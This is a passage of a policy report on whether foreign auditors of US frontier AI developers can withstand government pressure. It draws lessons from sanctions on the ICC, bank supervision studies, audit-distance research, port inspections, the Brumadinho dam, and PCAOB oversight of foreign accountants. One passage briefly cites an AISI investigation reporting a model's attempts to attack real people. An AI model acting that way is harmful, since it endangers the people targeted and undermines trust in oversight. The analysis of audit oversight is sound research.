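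On 9 October 2026 the US government sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. Americans now need a licence or an exemption to deal with the court, according to Steptoe's *Understanding U.S. Sanctions Against The International Criminal Court* (2026), although a temporary licence gives them 180 days to wind down their dealings. The court had prepared by replacing Microsoft software with open-source alternatives and finding new banking and health insurance, according to Financial Express' *US imposes fresh sanctions on ICC*. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) warns that companies outside American jurisdiction may still abandon the court to protect their access to US banks.

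The same measures would be even harder for an AI auditor to survive. The court can hold hearings without American customers, but a London firm that specialises in frontier AI probably has few customers outside the United States. If sanctions barred Americans from dealing with the firm, every Californian developer would have to end its contract, including developers the firm had never criticised. An American auditor would be safer from such sanctions, because the ICC order authorises them only against foreign persons.

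Britain could object, but that might not help much. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026) reports that it joined seven other countries in protesting against the October sanctions. The European Union has a stronger tool, a "blocking statute" that can forbid European companies to comply with foreign sanctions, but the Dutch foreign minister has called using it the "nuclear option". Anews' *EU Comission prepares for all scenarios to protect ICC amid US sanctions* (2026) reports that on 4 December the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, would not say whether the EU would use it for the court. Britain, which has left the EU, has its own version, but it was written for American measures against Cuba and Iran, so ministers would have to extend it.

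American courts have given only partial protection. On 23 November Judge Jesse Furman in New York ruled that the president had authority to sanction the ICC's judges, although they may still argue that Rubio acted arbitrarily, according to JNS's *International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions*. In a separate case he held that the First Amendment protects people who give evidence to the ICC, and his ruling covers anyone who provides or receives "speech-based services", according to Common Dreams' *'Landmark' Ruling Bars Trump From Punishing Americans Who Work With ICC*. By the same reasoning, an engineer in San Francisco might still be free to talk to a sanctioned auditor, though the auditor would still need a bank willing to serve it.

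Punishing a firm over an audit report would be a large step beyond punishing a court that sought to arrest an ally's prime minister. The ICC order doesn't cover AI audits, so the president would need another legal basis. Sanctions are much less likely than a lost contract, but an auditor that knows what happened to Khan's bank accounts may be more cautious even if no one threatens it.

### Local staff

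The Mintz Group, an American due diligence firm, does work that is more like an audit. In March 2023 Chinese authorities raided its Beijing office, detained all five employees there and closed the office. Mintz said it was licensed to do business in China and had obeyed the law (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023). The authorities held the five for two years and fined the firm $1.5 million for "unapproved statistical work", according to the BBC's *China frees staff of US consultancy firm after two years*.

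Reuters had reported that Mintz examined possible forced labour in supply chains linked to Xinjiang. This work may have prompted the raid, but the authorities have never explained the detentions, which came during a wider crackdown on consultancies. All five detained employees were Chinese nationals. Mintz's American ownership kept its headquarters out of the authorities' reach but did not protect its employees in Beijing.

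The United States has not treated any AI auditor this way, and Ahmed could at least ask a judge to prevent his arrest. But by the same rule of thumb, being based abroad mainly protects what the London firm keeps outside the United States.

| Measure | All staff and files in Britain | Some staff and files in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Ending access or other business | No protection | No protection |
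| Injunction from a Californian court | Largely blocked, but the developer can apply in London | Binds the American office directly |
| Arbitration award | No protection | No protection |
| US subpoena | Slowed, sometimes blocked | Little protection, even for some papers in London |
| Visa measures | More exposed than an American auditor: no site visits | More exposed again: staff may have to leave their homes |
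| Sanctions | More exposed than an American auditor | The same, and the government can freeze American assets at once |

### Why a government would press an auditor

A government might want to protect a developer it considers a national asset. A damaging report could frighten investors, help foreign competitors or give other countries a reason to restrict an American model. It could also embarrass officials who approved the model or bought it for their departments. A government at odds with a developer might instead press for a harsher report, which would compromise the audit just as badly.

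However, the US government has strong security reasons to want honest findings. It uses these models, and a foreign intelligence service could still find and exploit a flaw that an auditor left out of a report. Officials who intimidate auditors would soon have to take developers' word about systems that the officials barely understand.

This is a good argument against pressing an auditor to change its conclusions, but a weaker one against pressing it to withhold them from the public. A government can want accurate findings for itself and still not want them published. The White House's reported request to delay access to new models for Britain's AISI fits that preference. In the London firm's case, Washington might ask for a full private briefing and a year's delay before publication. Some delay would be reasonable if the developer needed time to fix a flaw that attackers could use. A delay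 would be hard to justify if the report mainly showed that managers had ignored a problem.

### The auditor's own government

The London firm may also face pressure from the British government, which wants the developers' investment and technology. In February 2025 the government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic to explore how Claude could improve public services. Its memorandum with OpenAI, signed that July, covers possible investment in British computing infrastructure and the use of AI in areas such as justice and education. In December it announced a partnership with Google DeepMind, which planned an automated research laboratory in Britain. Such memoranda are not legally binding, but ministers who have announced them have a reason to avoid a public quarrel with the company.

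AISI is closer to this conflict than a private firm would be, because it belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also negotiates with the developers. The agreements include cooperation with AISI, so they may improve its access to models while giving the department a reason to prefer lenient reports. AISI also depends on American consent, as the autumn's dispute over early access showed, so a British minister could worry about offending the US government as well as the company.

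Nobody has publicly shown that these agreements changed any of AISI's findings. The Mythos 5 investigation is some evidence that they didn't, because AISI described the model's attempts to attack real people even though Anthropic had signed its memorandum more than a year earlier. But one candid report can't rule out subtler effects, such as a softer summary or a result that AISI never published. To detect those, a researcher would need AISI's drafts and unpublished results, or tests of the same models by an evaluator whose government was not courting the developer.

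## Do auditors and inspectors from outside report more problems?

A foreign auditor that can withstand pressure is an improvement only if it reports problems that a domestic auditor would have missed or left out. No known study compares the two at AI developers, but researchers have made similar comparisons in banking, financial audit and shipping, where the outsider may come from another level of government, another city or another country. Outsiders were stricter in banking, but nearby auditors did better in American financial audits.

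### Federal and state examiners at American banks

Some of the best evidence comes from bank examinations in the United States. Since the mid-1990s, under a rule Congress passed to reduce banks' paperwork, state and federal examiners have taken turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, which are licensed by a state rather than the national government. They switch every 12 or 18 months, depending on the bank's size. The bank doesn't choose who comes next, so if the two rate it differently, the reason is probably the examiner and not the bank.

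Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used the rotation between federal and state examiners to compare 45,102 ratings of 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010. Examiners rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) based on its capital, assets, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market risk. Federal examiners rated the same bank 0.095 points worse on average, about a third of the usual variation in a single bank's rating over time. Because ratings normally move by a whole point, this is roughly equivalent to federal examiners rating one bank in ten a full point worse than state examiners would have. The gap was widest for management, where examiners have the most discretion.

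Federal examiners made 62 per cent of all downgrades. The paper describes them as almost twice as likely as state examiners to downgrade a bank, but its counts (3,665 federal downgrades and 2,281 state downgrades) give a ratio of about 1.6. State examiners made 55 per cent of the upgrades, so they partly reversed the federal downgrades.

Strict examiners aren't necessarily accurate, so Agarwal and colleagues checked what later happened to banks that federal examiners had rated more harshly than state examiners had. When the gap between the two ratings was one standard deviation wider, a bank was 40 per cent more likely to become a "problem bank", meaning one rated 4 or 5. The same supervisors assign those ratings, so the test partly compares their opinions with their later opinions. Bank failures are harder to dispute, and the gap was also wider in states where more banks failed. This makes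 it less likely that the federal examiners were merely fussy, though, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that lenient examiners caused the failures.

Both kinds of examiner could see the bank's records, so access explains little of the difference. Local economic conditions explain more, since state examiners were about 50 per cent more lenient relative to federal ones when their state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher. This looks like a failure of reporting, in which an examiner sees that a bank is weak but hesitates to lower its rating while local people are losing their jobs. States with more experienced examiners were closer to the federal standard, so there was also some failure of recognition.

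Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the "revolving door", the theory that examiners go easy on banks because they hope to work for them. Examiners moved into finance less often in the lenient states. However, the paper treats such moves as a sign of ability. Able examiners may be stricter and more employable, which could hide a revolving-door effect on some examiners. The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* keeps the conclusion about revolving doors and says that resources mattered only "to some extent".

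The outsiders in this study were federal officials working under American law, and their advantage was that they answered to the whole country rather than to a single state. Federal auditors of a frontier AI developer could lack that advantage, because the federal government may care about the national AI industry much as a state examiner cares about local banks. A foreign auditor would avoid that bias but might share its own government's.

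### European supervisors at German banks

A European reform came closer to putting foreigners in charge. On 4 November 2014, the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks from national authorities. Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, studied 43 German banks, of which 29 moved to the ECB and 14 stayed with German supervisors.

They compared the risk weights that different banks gave to loans to the same firm at the same time. A risk weight determines how much of a loan counts when a supervisor calculates the capital a bank must hold. At a 50 per cent weight, a €1 million loan counts as €500,000. These banks calculated the weights with their own models, but supervisors had to approve the models and could demand changes.

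After the move, the banks supervised by the ECB raised their risk weights by 7.1 percentage points relative to the other banks for loans to the same firm. Their losses on those loans did not rise relative to the other banks' losses, so the likely cause was stricter supervision rather than riskier lending.

The make-up of the supervisory teams supports this. Each ECB team had a coordinator from outside the bank's home country, but the ECB was short of staff at first, and the teams at its smaller banks consisted mostly of national supervisors. When those banks are excluded, the effect rises to 8.4 points. Among banks of similar size and complexity, teams with a smaller share of German supervisors were stricter, and risk weights rose by 2.2 points more at their banks.

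Some of that strictness was clearly justified. Under German supervision, larger banks used risk weights 8.2 points lower than smaller banks did for the same firms, even though the larger banks' loss rates on those loans were 0.6 percentage points higher. The difference in risk weights disappeared after the ECB took over, so the national supervisors had apparently let large banks understate their risks.

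But the ECB also seems to have known less about the banks. Haselmann and colleagues measured how well each group's models separated borrowers who later defaulted from those who didn't, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At the banks that stayed with the German supervisors, the score rose from 0.518 to 0.585. At the larger ECB banks, it fell slightly, from 0.634 to 0.614. The ECB banks' models had become more conservative overall but no better at identifying borrowers who would default.

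Of the steps from evidence to disclosure, reporting improved and recognition got slightly worse. The decline may be temporary, because the ECB was new to the job and short-staffed. The banks under German supervisors also started from a lower score and had more room to improve.

Haselmann and colleagues explain local leniency less charitably than Agarwal and colleagues do. The German supervisors favoured large banks but not troubled ones, which suggests that they were serving their own interests, perhaps because large banks can offer better jobs or spend more on lobbying. This evidence is suggestive at best, because large banks also matter more to the national economy, and a supervisor not seeking a future job there might treat them gently for that reason.

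The ECB's supervisors were outsiders because of whom they answered to, even though the ECB is based in Frankfurt, the same city as Deutsche Bank and Commerzbank, two of Germany's largest banks. They also had legal power over German banks because Germany had agreed to share that power with other countries. A London firm that audits a Californian developer has no comparable legal power.

Stricter supervision also moved some of the risk elsewhere. Banks supervised by the ECB cut their lending to the same firms by about 10 per cent relative to the other banks, and riskier borrowers shifted towards banks under national supervision. *Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risktaking* (Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues) likewise found that supranational supervision reduced lending to high-risk firms, using data from 15 European credit registers. If outside auditors covered only the largest AI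 developers, some risky work might move to smaller companies, although a frontier training run is much harder to move than a loan.

### Why a nearby auditor may see more

The evidence from financial audit points the other way. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *Geographic Proximity between Auditor and Client*, studied 12,439 sets of annual accounts of American companies from 2002 to 2005. They counted an auditor as local if its office was in the same metropolitan area as the client's headquarters, and in a second version also if it was within 100 kilometres. An outsider here was therefore an auditor from another American city. About 80 per cent of the audits were local by the first definition.

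Choi and colleagues looked for signs of manipulation that had survived in companies' published accounts, rather than counting the problems that auditors reported. A company's profit depends partly on accruals, which are adjustments for things like bills that customers haven't paid yet. Managers can make a bad year look better by assuming that customers will pay more of those bills than is likely. A statistical model predicts a company's normal accruals from its sales, property and cash flow, and large deviations from that prediction suggest that managers have been adjusting the numbers. The deviations were smaller at companies with local auditors.

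The likely reason is that local auditors know more about their clients. They can visit more often, talk informally with employees and suppliers, and follow the local news. A local auditor may hear, for example, that an important customer is close to bankruptcy and challenge the client's claim that the customer will pay. The advantage shrank or vanished for companies with many business lines or operations in many places, as one would expect if it came from being close to headquarters. Being near a client also makes friendship more likely, but among these American companies the benefit of knowing more seems to have outweighed the harm of being too familiar.

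*Does Distance Matter?* finds that audit quality was lower when the audit partner, the senior accountant who leads the audit, lived farther from the client. About half of the partners had clients with headquarters more than 100 kilometres away. The effect was weaker where the partner could take a direct flight, so ease of visiting seems to matter more than where auditors come from. A foreign evaluator's work might suffer little from distance if they spend months inside a developer's office, but it would suffer much more if they only test models from abroad.

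The link with distance may also arise because companies choose their auditors, and a company with something to hide may prefer an auditor who rarely visits. Choi and colleagues adjusted for this statistically. They also looked at 50 Californian companies whose auditors were at least 300 miles away. Sixteen had other major sites in the auditor's state, and four had moved to California and kept their old auditor. The other 30 had no such obvious reason for choosing a distant auditor.

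Distance did not affect every part of an audit. Choi and colleagues found no link between distance and an auditor's willingness to warn that a client might go out of business, and neither did an earlier group of researchers. Such warnings are rare and hard to overlook, whereas spotting unusual accruals requires detailed knowledge of the client. A foreign AI auditor may likewise do well at reporting a dangerous capability that shows up plainly in a test, but would probably find it harder to judge whether a developer's staff follow the monitoring procedures they describe.

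Choi and colleagues also cite two studies from China in which local auditors did worse than distant ones. Local governments often controlled the companies and could also influence the auditors. Where a government has that much interest in the result, an outside auditor's independence may matter more than a local auditor's knowledge. American AI developers are private companies, but the same problem could arise if the US government pressured domestic auditors to protect the developers.

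### Foreign ships in port

In shipping, the country that registers a merchant ship, called its flag state, is responsible for making sure the ship is safe. Many flag states leave much of this work to classification societies, private organisations that shipowners typically choose and pay to survey their ships. Under port state control, inspectors in the countries a ship visits can also board it, check it against international rules and keep it in port until the owner repairs serious defects.

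The Paris Memorandum, an agreement that coordinates port inspections of ships in Europe and Canada, covers roughly 17,000 inspections a year. Inspectors find at least one deficiency in about half of them, often in fire safety, and in recent years have detained the ship in around 3 or 4 per cent. Most of these ships arrive with certificates from their flag state or its surveyors. Port inspectors find both problems that the earlier surveyors missed or tolerated and problems that developed later. The totals don't separate the two, so they can't be used to judge how honest the earlier surveyors were.

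Inspections seem to improve ships. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) estimated from Swedish inspection records for 1996 to 2001 that a ship had 63 per cent fewer deficiencies at its next inspection. Part of the drop may be chance, since a ship with an unusually bad result tends to do better the next time anyway.

Port states deliberately treat flags differently. Under the Paris system, inspectors visit a ship more often if its flag, owner or classification society has a poor record, or if it is old or of a riskier type. This is a sensible way to use scarce inspectors, but it makes raw detention rates a poor measure of bias. Inspectors who expect trouble from a flag may also look harder and find more. Knapp and Franses (2007) compared inspections across several regions and found that similar deficiencies led to detention more often in some than in others. A ship's result therefore depends partly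 on where it docks, even though the rules are international.

Port inspectors work for a different country from the one where the ship is registered, but they are closer to the ship than officials in Liberia or the Marshall Islands, where many shipowners register vessels that rarely go there. Port states also have their own reason to be strict, because an unsafe tanker could pollute their coast. Their main advantage is access, since a ship has to submit to Dutch inspectors to unload its cargo in Rotterdam.

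The closest equivalent for AI is the EU's AI Office, which can examine an American model because the developer sells it in Europe. The comparison is limited because a ship in port has its engine room aboard for inspectors to see, whereas a developer can sell a model in Europe and keep its internal models, training records and staff in California.

### The Brumadinho dam

An outsider that depends on its client's money is in a much weaker position than a port inspector. On 25 January 2019, a dam collapsed at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. The dam held back tailings, the wet waste left from processing ore, and the mud killed 270 people, many of them Vale's employees and contractors.

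In June and September 2018, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company based in Munich, had declared the dam stable. Vale chose and paid the auditor. TÜV SÜD also did consulting work for Vale, so it had more to lose from a dispute with the company.

The danger at the Brumadinho dam was liquefaction, in which wet material that seems solid suddenly loses its strength and flows. Engineers measure the margin against this by the factor of safety, which is the strength of the material divided by the stress on it. At 1.0 the dam is about to fail. TÜV SÜD calculated a factor of 1.09, although experts who advised Vale had recommended at least 1.3.

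TÜV SÜD's engineers saw the problem. In May 2018, one of them emailed colleagues that, strictly speaking, the results so far meant they could not sign the declaration. He expected Vale to corner them, as it always did, and ask whether they would sign anyway. After the collapse, he told police that a Vale manager had asked him whether TÜV SÜD would sign, and that he took the question as a threat to the contract. Vale has denied knowing of any imminent danger, and TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility for the disaster.

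According to Brazilian prosecutors, Vale had also asked the Brazilian arm of Tractebel, an engineering company with a French parent, to certify the dam that year. Tractebel refused, and Vale gave the job to TÜV SÜD. Both firms had European owners, so foreign ownership can't explain why only one signed. Foreign ownership also offered little protection, because Vale could replace an auditor that refused.

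If the email and the prosecutors' account are accurate, TÜV SÜD had the data and recognised that the margin was too small, but the audit failed at the reporting step. Its German headquarters could have supported engineers who wanted to refuse, but the people who signed worked in Brazil for a business that depended on Brazilian mining companies. A single disaster can't establish how often foreign-owned auditors give in, because successful refusals rarely make the news, but it does show that a foreign parent company doesn't guarantee a refusal. In another such case, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of a French company that made breast implants from unauthorised silicone.

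The court cases have been slow. In January 2020, state prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, 11 from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD, and charged both companies with environmental crimes. Brazil's Supreme Court later ruled that the case belonged in the federal courts, so federal prosecutors had to refile the charges in January 2023. In March 2024, an appeals court removed Vale's former chief executive from the case, and the prosecutors appealed. The trial court scheduled hearings from February 2026 into 2027, so a verdict is unlikely before 2027.

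In 2021, Vale agreed to pay 37.7 billion reais (about $7 billion at the time) in a settlement with the state of Minas Gerais and other public authorities. In 2023, it agreed to pay $55.9 million to settle claims by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had misled investors about the safety of its dams.

Because TÜV SÜD is German, victims could also take legal action in Germany, though having a foreign parent had not stopped the auditor from certifying the dam. In October 2019, relatives of the dead filed a criminal complaint in Munich against the company and one of its German managers. A civil case seeking compensation from TÜV SÜD had its first hearing there in September 2021, and by early 2025 the court had not decided whether the company was liable.

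### What changes when the developer hires the outsider

The law gives bank supervisors and port inspectors access to the companies they inspect, and those companies can't dismiss them. A foreign AI auditor usually has neither advantage. The results of supervisors and inspectors therefore show what outsiders can do with legal backing, but are much weaker evidence of what a foreign firm can do under a contract.

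Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the difference. The domestic auditor in the earlier example would disclose 28 per cent of serious problems. Suppose an outsider knows the company less well, so its chance of recognising a problem is 0.6 instead of 0.7. With a supervisor's legal access and security, its access and reporting might both be 0.8, and it would disclose 38.4 per cent (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8). If it had to negotiate for access and feared losing the contract, access might fall to 0.4 and reporting to 0.5, and it would disclose only 12 per cent (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5).

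The ECB's joint teams keep some local knowledge by having a foreign coordinator lead supervisors from the bank's own country, who know its history and market. An AI audit could likewise put a lead auditor from abroad in charge of domestic specialists. Haselmann and colleagues' results suggest that the mix of local and foreign members would matter, because the ECB's teams were stricter when they had fewer local members, but the supervisors who stayed local seem to have had better information. An AI audit team would also have to decide whether the foreign lead could publish a conclusion based on evidence that only the domestic members were allowed to see.

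## Who holds an auditor to account when it is out of legal reach?

Being outside the legal reach of a developer's government protects a candid auditor, but it also makes a careless or dishonest one harder to hold to account. Suppose a London firm certifies a Californian developer's safeguards after skipping half the tests its report describes. An American official would need British help to read the firm's notes, and the British review that can slow an attempt to intimidate the firm would also slow this request. Financial regulators have faced this problem for more than twenty years, because American investors buy shares in companies whose auditors work in Shanghai or Zurich.

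### Why an American board inspects foreign accountants

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It is a nonprofit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States must register with the board and let its staff inspect them. The inspectors pick some of a firm's past audits and read the working papers, which are the auditor's record of what it tested, what evidence it gathered and how it reached its opinion. They judge whether the evidence was good enough to support that opinion.

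Foreign firms come under the same law if they audit a US-listed company or do a substantial part of the audit, as the PCAOB explains. By the end of 2024, it had inspected firms in 58 jurisdictions outside the United States. Its staff inspect firms alone or with the home country's regulator. According to the PCAOB's *Inspections of Non-U.S. Firms*, the board may rely partly on that regulator's work.

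Registration lets the board discipline firms that an American court could hardly reach. A small firm in Hong Kong may have no property in the United States, but it can't keep its US-listed clients unless it is registered. In July 2025 the board revoked the registration of one such firm, Centurion ZD, over its audits of the coffee chain Luckin and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025). The firm and its only partner also agreed to a $75,000 fine, a much lighter penalty than losing the right to audit US-listed companies.

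The board is sometimes slow to use its powers. In July 2026 it revoked another Hong Kong firm's registration over failings in six audits, its first enforcement order since January (Thomson Reuters, *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January*). In November it moved to withdraw registration from 97 firms together, the largest such group in its history (O'Bannon, 2026, *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*).

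Several governments at first refused to let the board inspect auditors in their countries. In 2010 it listed more than 400 foreign companies whose auditors it could not inspect because the European Commission, China and Switzerland objected, according to The Accountant. American law had barred the board from sharing confidential information with foreign regulators, so cooperation would have been one-sided. Congress changed this the same year, and Compliance Week reports that agreements with Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain were among those that followed. By 2021 the board could report that foreign regulators had cooperated "with rare exceptions" (Federal Register, 2021), though China was the main one.

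### Ten years of argument over Chinese working papers

In December 2012 the SEC brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of five accounting networks: Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG, PwC and BDO. The firms had refused to hand over their working papers on nine US-listed Chinese companies that the SEC was investigating for possible fraud. They said Chinese secrecy law and instructions from Chinese regulators forbade it, and they may well have been right about Chinese law. But in January 2014 an SEC administrative judge found that they had taken on US-listed clients knowing they could not meet their American duties, and he barred four of them from auditing US-listed companies for six months.

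The bar never took effect. The firms appealed, China's securities regulator began passing some documents to the SEC, and in February 2015 the four firms settled for $500,000 each. Enforcing the bar would have been awkward for the SEC because it would have left many honest companies without an auditor, including American multinationals whose Chinese subsidiaries the firms audited.

That case concerned documents for particular investigations, whereas the PCAOB wanted to inspect the firms routinely. It signed a memorandum with the Chinese authorities in 2013, but talks later broke down (Accounting Today, *PCAOB strikes deals with Belgian and French audit overseers*). Sixteen registered firms in mainland China and Hong Kong audited nearly 200 companies under the PCAOB's authority in 2020. The board reported in 2021 that it had never managed a full inspection of a firm based in mainland China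 (Mondaq, *PCAOB Designates China and Hong Kong Unavailable for Audit Investigations*).

Congress then put pressure on the audited companies. Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020, the PCAOB determines whether a foreign authority is preventing it from fully inspecting the audit firms in a given place. If so, the SEC must identify the companies that use those firms, and a company identified three years in a row loses its American listing. Congress cut this to two years in December 2022. By then the SEC had identified more than 170 companies, according to the National Law Review. The law gave Chinese companies with billions of dollars of shares trading in New York a strong reason to want their government to allow the inspections.

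On 26 August 2022 the two sides signed an agreement that promised the board access to the working papers and staff of any firm it chose. The board's chair, Erica Williams, said this access came "with no loopholes and no exceptions" (Compliance Week, *‘A step in the process’*). That autumn the board tested the agreement by inspecting KPMG Huazhen on the mainland and PwC in Hong Kong, and in December it declared that it had complete access. Williams said that only the threat of delisting had made this possible (Compliance Week, *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*). She had an interest in praising a law that her board applied, but access did come within two years of the act, after a decade in which negotiation alone had failed.

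The inspection reports, published in May 2023, covered four audits at each firm. In all four of KPMG Huazhen's and three of PwC Hong Kong's, the inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Across all the firms that the PCAOB inspected in 2022, about 40 per cent of the audits reviewed had this deficiency. If the rate at these two firms had been no higher, and the inspectors had picked the eight audits at random, the chance of finding seven or more deficient ones would have been below 1 per cent.

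But the inspectors look for audits where mistakes are likely, and eight audits is a small sample. A deficiency means that the auditor had not done enough to know whether the client's accounts were accurate, not that they were false. Williams added that firms often do badly the first time the board inspects them, wherever they are. This partly excuses the two firms, but it is also the best reason to worry about auditors whom nobody inspects.

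In November 2023 the PCAOB fined three China-based firms and four people a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*. PwC's mainland China and Hong Kong firms paid most of it, because their staff had shared answers to internal tests on US auditing rules.

The agreement was still in place in late 2026, under some strain. In February, SEC chair Paul Atkins told a Senate committee that new members of the PCAOB would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). No one has publicly shown that it was. In October the PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, watched an inspection in Shanghai, and met the securities regulator and a deputy finance minister. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that this was the first visit to the mainland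 by a head of the board, four years into the agreement. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes the trip as part of an effort to preserve the agreement. Delisting is still possible, since the board must consider at least once a year whether to declare a country closed again.

### Did inspection make foreign auditors better?

Some countries refused to admit the PCAOB's inspectors, which gave researchers a rare comparison. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign companies that were all subject to the SEC's rules, some with auditors in those countries and others with auditors in countries that let the inspectors in.

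Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. These advantages appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator. Foreign inspection therefore helped even where there was a national regulator, perhaps because that regulator had less reason to care about investors in New York.

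An auditor that fears an inspector can protect itself by warning too often, so more warnings are not necessarily more accurate. The signs of manipulated profits are harder to explain by self-protection.

A bigger difficulty is that governments did not decide at random whether to admit the inspectors. China differs from Canada in many ways that affect accounts. Comparing the same countries before and after inspections began accounts for differences that stay constant, but not for other changes in the same period. Many small Chinese companies reached the American market late in that decade by merging with dormant listed companies, and several turned out to be frauds. An influx of bad clients could make auditors in a country that kept inspectors out look worse even if inspection had no effect.

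Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, examined companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but whose auditors also had US-listed clients. The PCAOB would not normally review the audits of these companies, yet their quality improved after the auditor's first inspection, and by more than the threat of inspection alone could explain. The auditors seem to have changed how they worked in general, not just on the audits that an inspector might review. Registering auditors without ever inspecting them would presumably achieve less.

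Investors seem to have noticed as well. Shroff's *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (2019) looked at what companies did after the board published a report that found no deficiencies at their auditor. The sample came from 35 countries outside the United States and left out companies under American securities rules, because other parts of those rules could have affected the result (CFO). Shroff compared the change at affected companies with the change at others over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. An early version of the paper, *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, matched each affected company with a similar one for this comparison.

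After a clean report, companies raised additional outside capital worth 1.4 per cent of their assets and increased investment by 0.5 per cent of assets. The effects were larger at companies that had trouble raising money, which fits the idea that lenders and shareholders had withheld money because they didn't trust the accounts.

However, careful auditors are more likely to earn clean reports, and they may also attract clients that are about to expand. In that case, some of the growth would have happened anyway. If a clean report did cause the growth, it may have done so only because investors learned from it which auditors were already good.

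Lamoreaux and Shroff each compared foreign auditors that an outside overseer could check with foreign auditors that it couldn't. Neither compared foreign auditors with domestic ones, which would be less useful to anyone deciding on what terms to accept an audit from abroad.

### Suing the certifier at home

People harmed by a bad audit can also sue the auditor. Relatives of those killed at Brumadinho are suing TÜV SÜD in Germany. A certifier might try to block such a case by arguing that it acted for a foreign state, because states are generally immune from lawsuits in one another's courts.

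In 2006 the ferry Al-Salam Boccaccio 98 sank in the Red Sea, and more than 1,000 people died. The ship sailed under the flag of Panama, which had delegated the job of checking and certifying it to the Italian company Rina. Survivors and relatives of the dead sued Rina in Genoa, where it is based, and claimed that its work had caused the sinking (Agence Europe, *Italian companies which certified a sinking Panamanian vessel*). Rina replied that it had exercised Panama's sovereign powers. The victims answered that this was an ordinary civil claim against a company with its seat in Italy (passages of the judgment reproduced in Conflict of Laws, *ECJ, judgment of 7 May 2020, C-641/18, Rina*, 2020).

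The Genoa court asked the EU's Court of Justice for guidance, and in May 2020 it received an answer that favoured the victims. According to the Court of Justice's press release, *Judgment in Case C-641/18* (2020), Rina could claim immunity only for activities that exercised Panama's public powers, and acting on a state's instructions was not enough. Rina had worked for a fee under a commercial contract and checked the ship against requirements that others had set. The Court of Justice left the final decision on immunity to the Genoa court.

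An AI auditor that a government licenses or appoints would probably be in a similar position to Rina in an EU court if it only checked models against rules that officials wrote. It would have a better claim to immunity if the government let it write the rules or forbid a release, because those decisions normally belong to a state.

The ruling came 14 years after the ship sank, and it settled which court could hear the case, not whether Rina had done anything wrong. The victims were able to sue the certifier where its office and money were, an advantage a Californian might lack. Someone in San Francisco who won a judgment there against a London auditor would still have to get an English court to recognise it, so it may be simpler to sue in London from the start.

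English law would then limit who can recover damages. In 1995 the House of Lords held that a Japanese classification society owed no duty of care to the owners of cargo that sank with a ship the society's surveyor had allowed to sail. Three years later the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a light aircraft owed a duty of care to a passenger injured when it crashed. So a London AI auditor might be liable to people physically hurt by a dangerous system, while companies that only lost money would have a much weaker claim. Either group would have to prove that a better audit would have prevented the harm, and most of the evidence would be in the auditor's confidential papers.

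### What an overseer of foreign AI auditors would need

An overseer can act before something goes wrong, while a lawsuit can only begin afterwards. The PCAOB's experience suggests, however, that an overseer needs access to the auditor's working papers, the power to withdraw recognition, and agreements with the countries where auditors are based.

An overseer needs to see the auditor's working papers, because it can't tell from the final report alone whether the audit was thorough. In an AI audit, those papers would contain some of the developer's most sensitive material, such as transcripts of unreleased models and details of training. An overseer would most want to see the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. The confidentiality contract between developer and auditor would therefore need an exception for the overseer. Export controls could also block a foreign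 overseer, just as they can block a foreign auditor. Keeping the papers in a guarded room in San Francisco would let an American overseer read them, but it would also put a London firm's notes within reach of an American subpoena.

No overseer is known to have inspected an AI auditor's working papers. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, federal review of reports and redactions would help expose developers that hide too much. But it could miss lazy auditing, because an auditor who checked little can still write a complete and unredacted report.

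*Withdrawal of recognition.* The same bill would let the government take away an auditor's licence. California's new registry and voluntary framework could develop into something similar, but so far a developer loses little by using an auditor that is in neither. *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026) reports that the PCAOB announced a "Super Intelligence Unit" and an International Unit in November 2026. The Super Intelligence Unit belongs to the division that enforces the rules for audits of company accounts, so Congress would have to pass a law before the unit could discipline anyone for a bad safety audit.

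The power to strike off an auditor is also weaker when there are few auditors. The SEC's case against the Chinese affiliates ended in a modest settlement partly because nobody could easily replace them. Only a handful of organisations can currently evaluate a frontier model from the inside. If an overseer struck off one of the best of them, developers might have no qualified auditor for months, and the auditor would know this. The threat of a smaller penalty, such as a fine, a published reprimand or a ban on the individual who signed the report, would be more believable.

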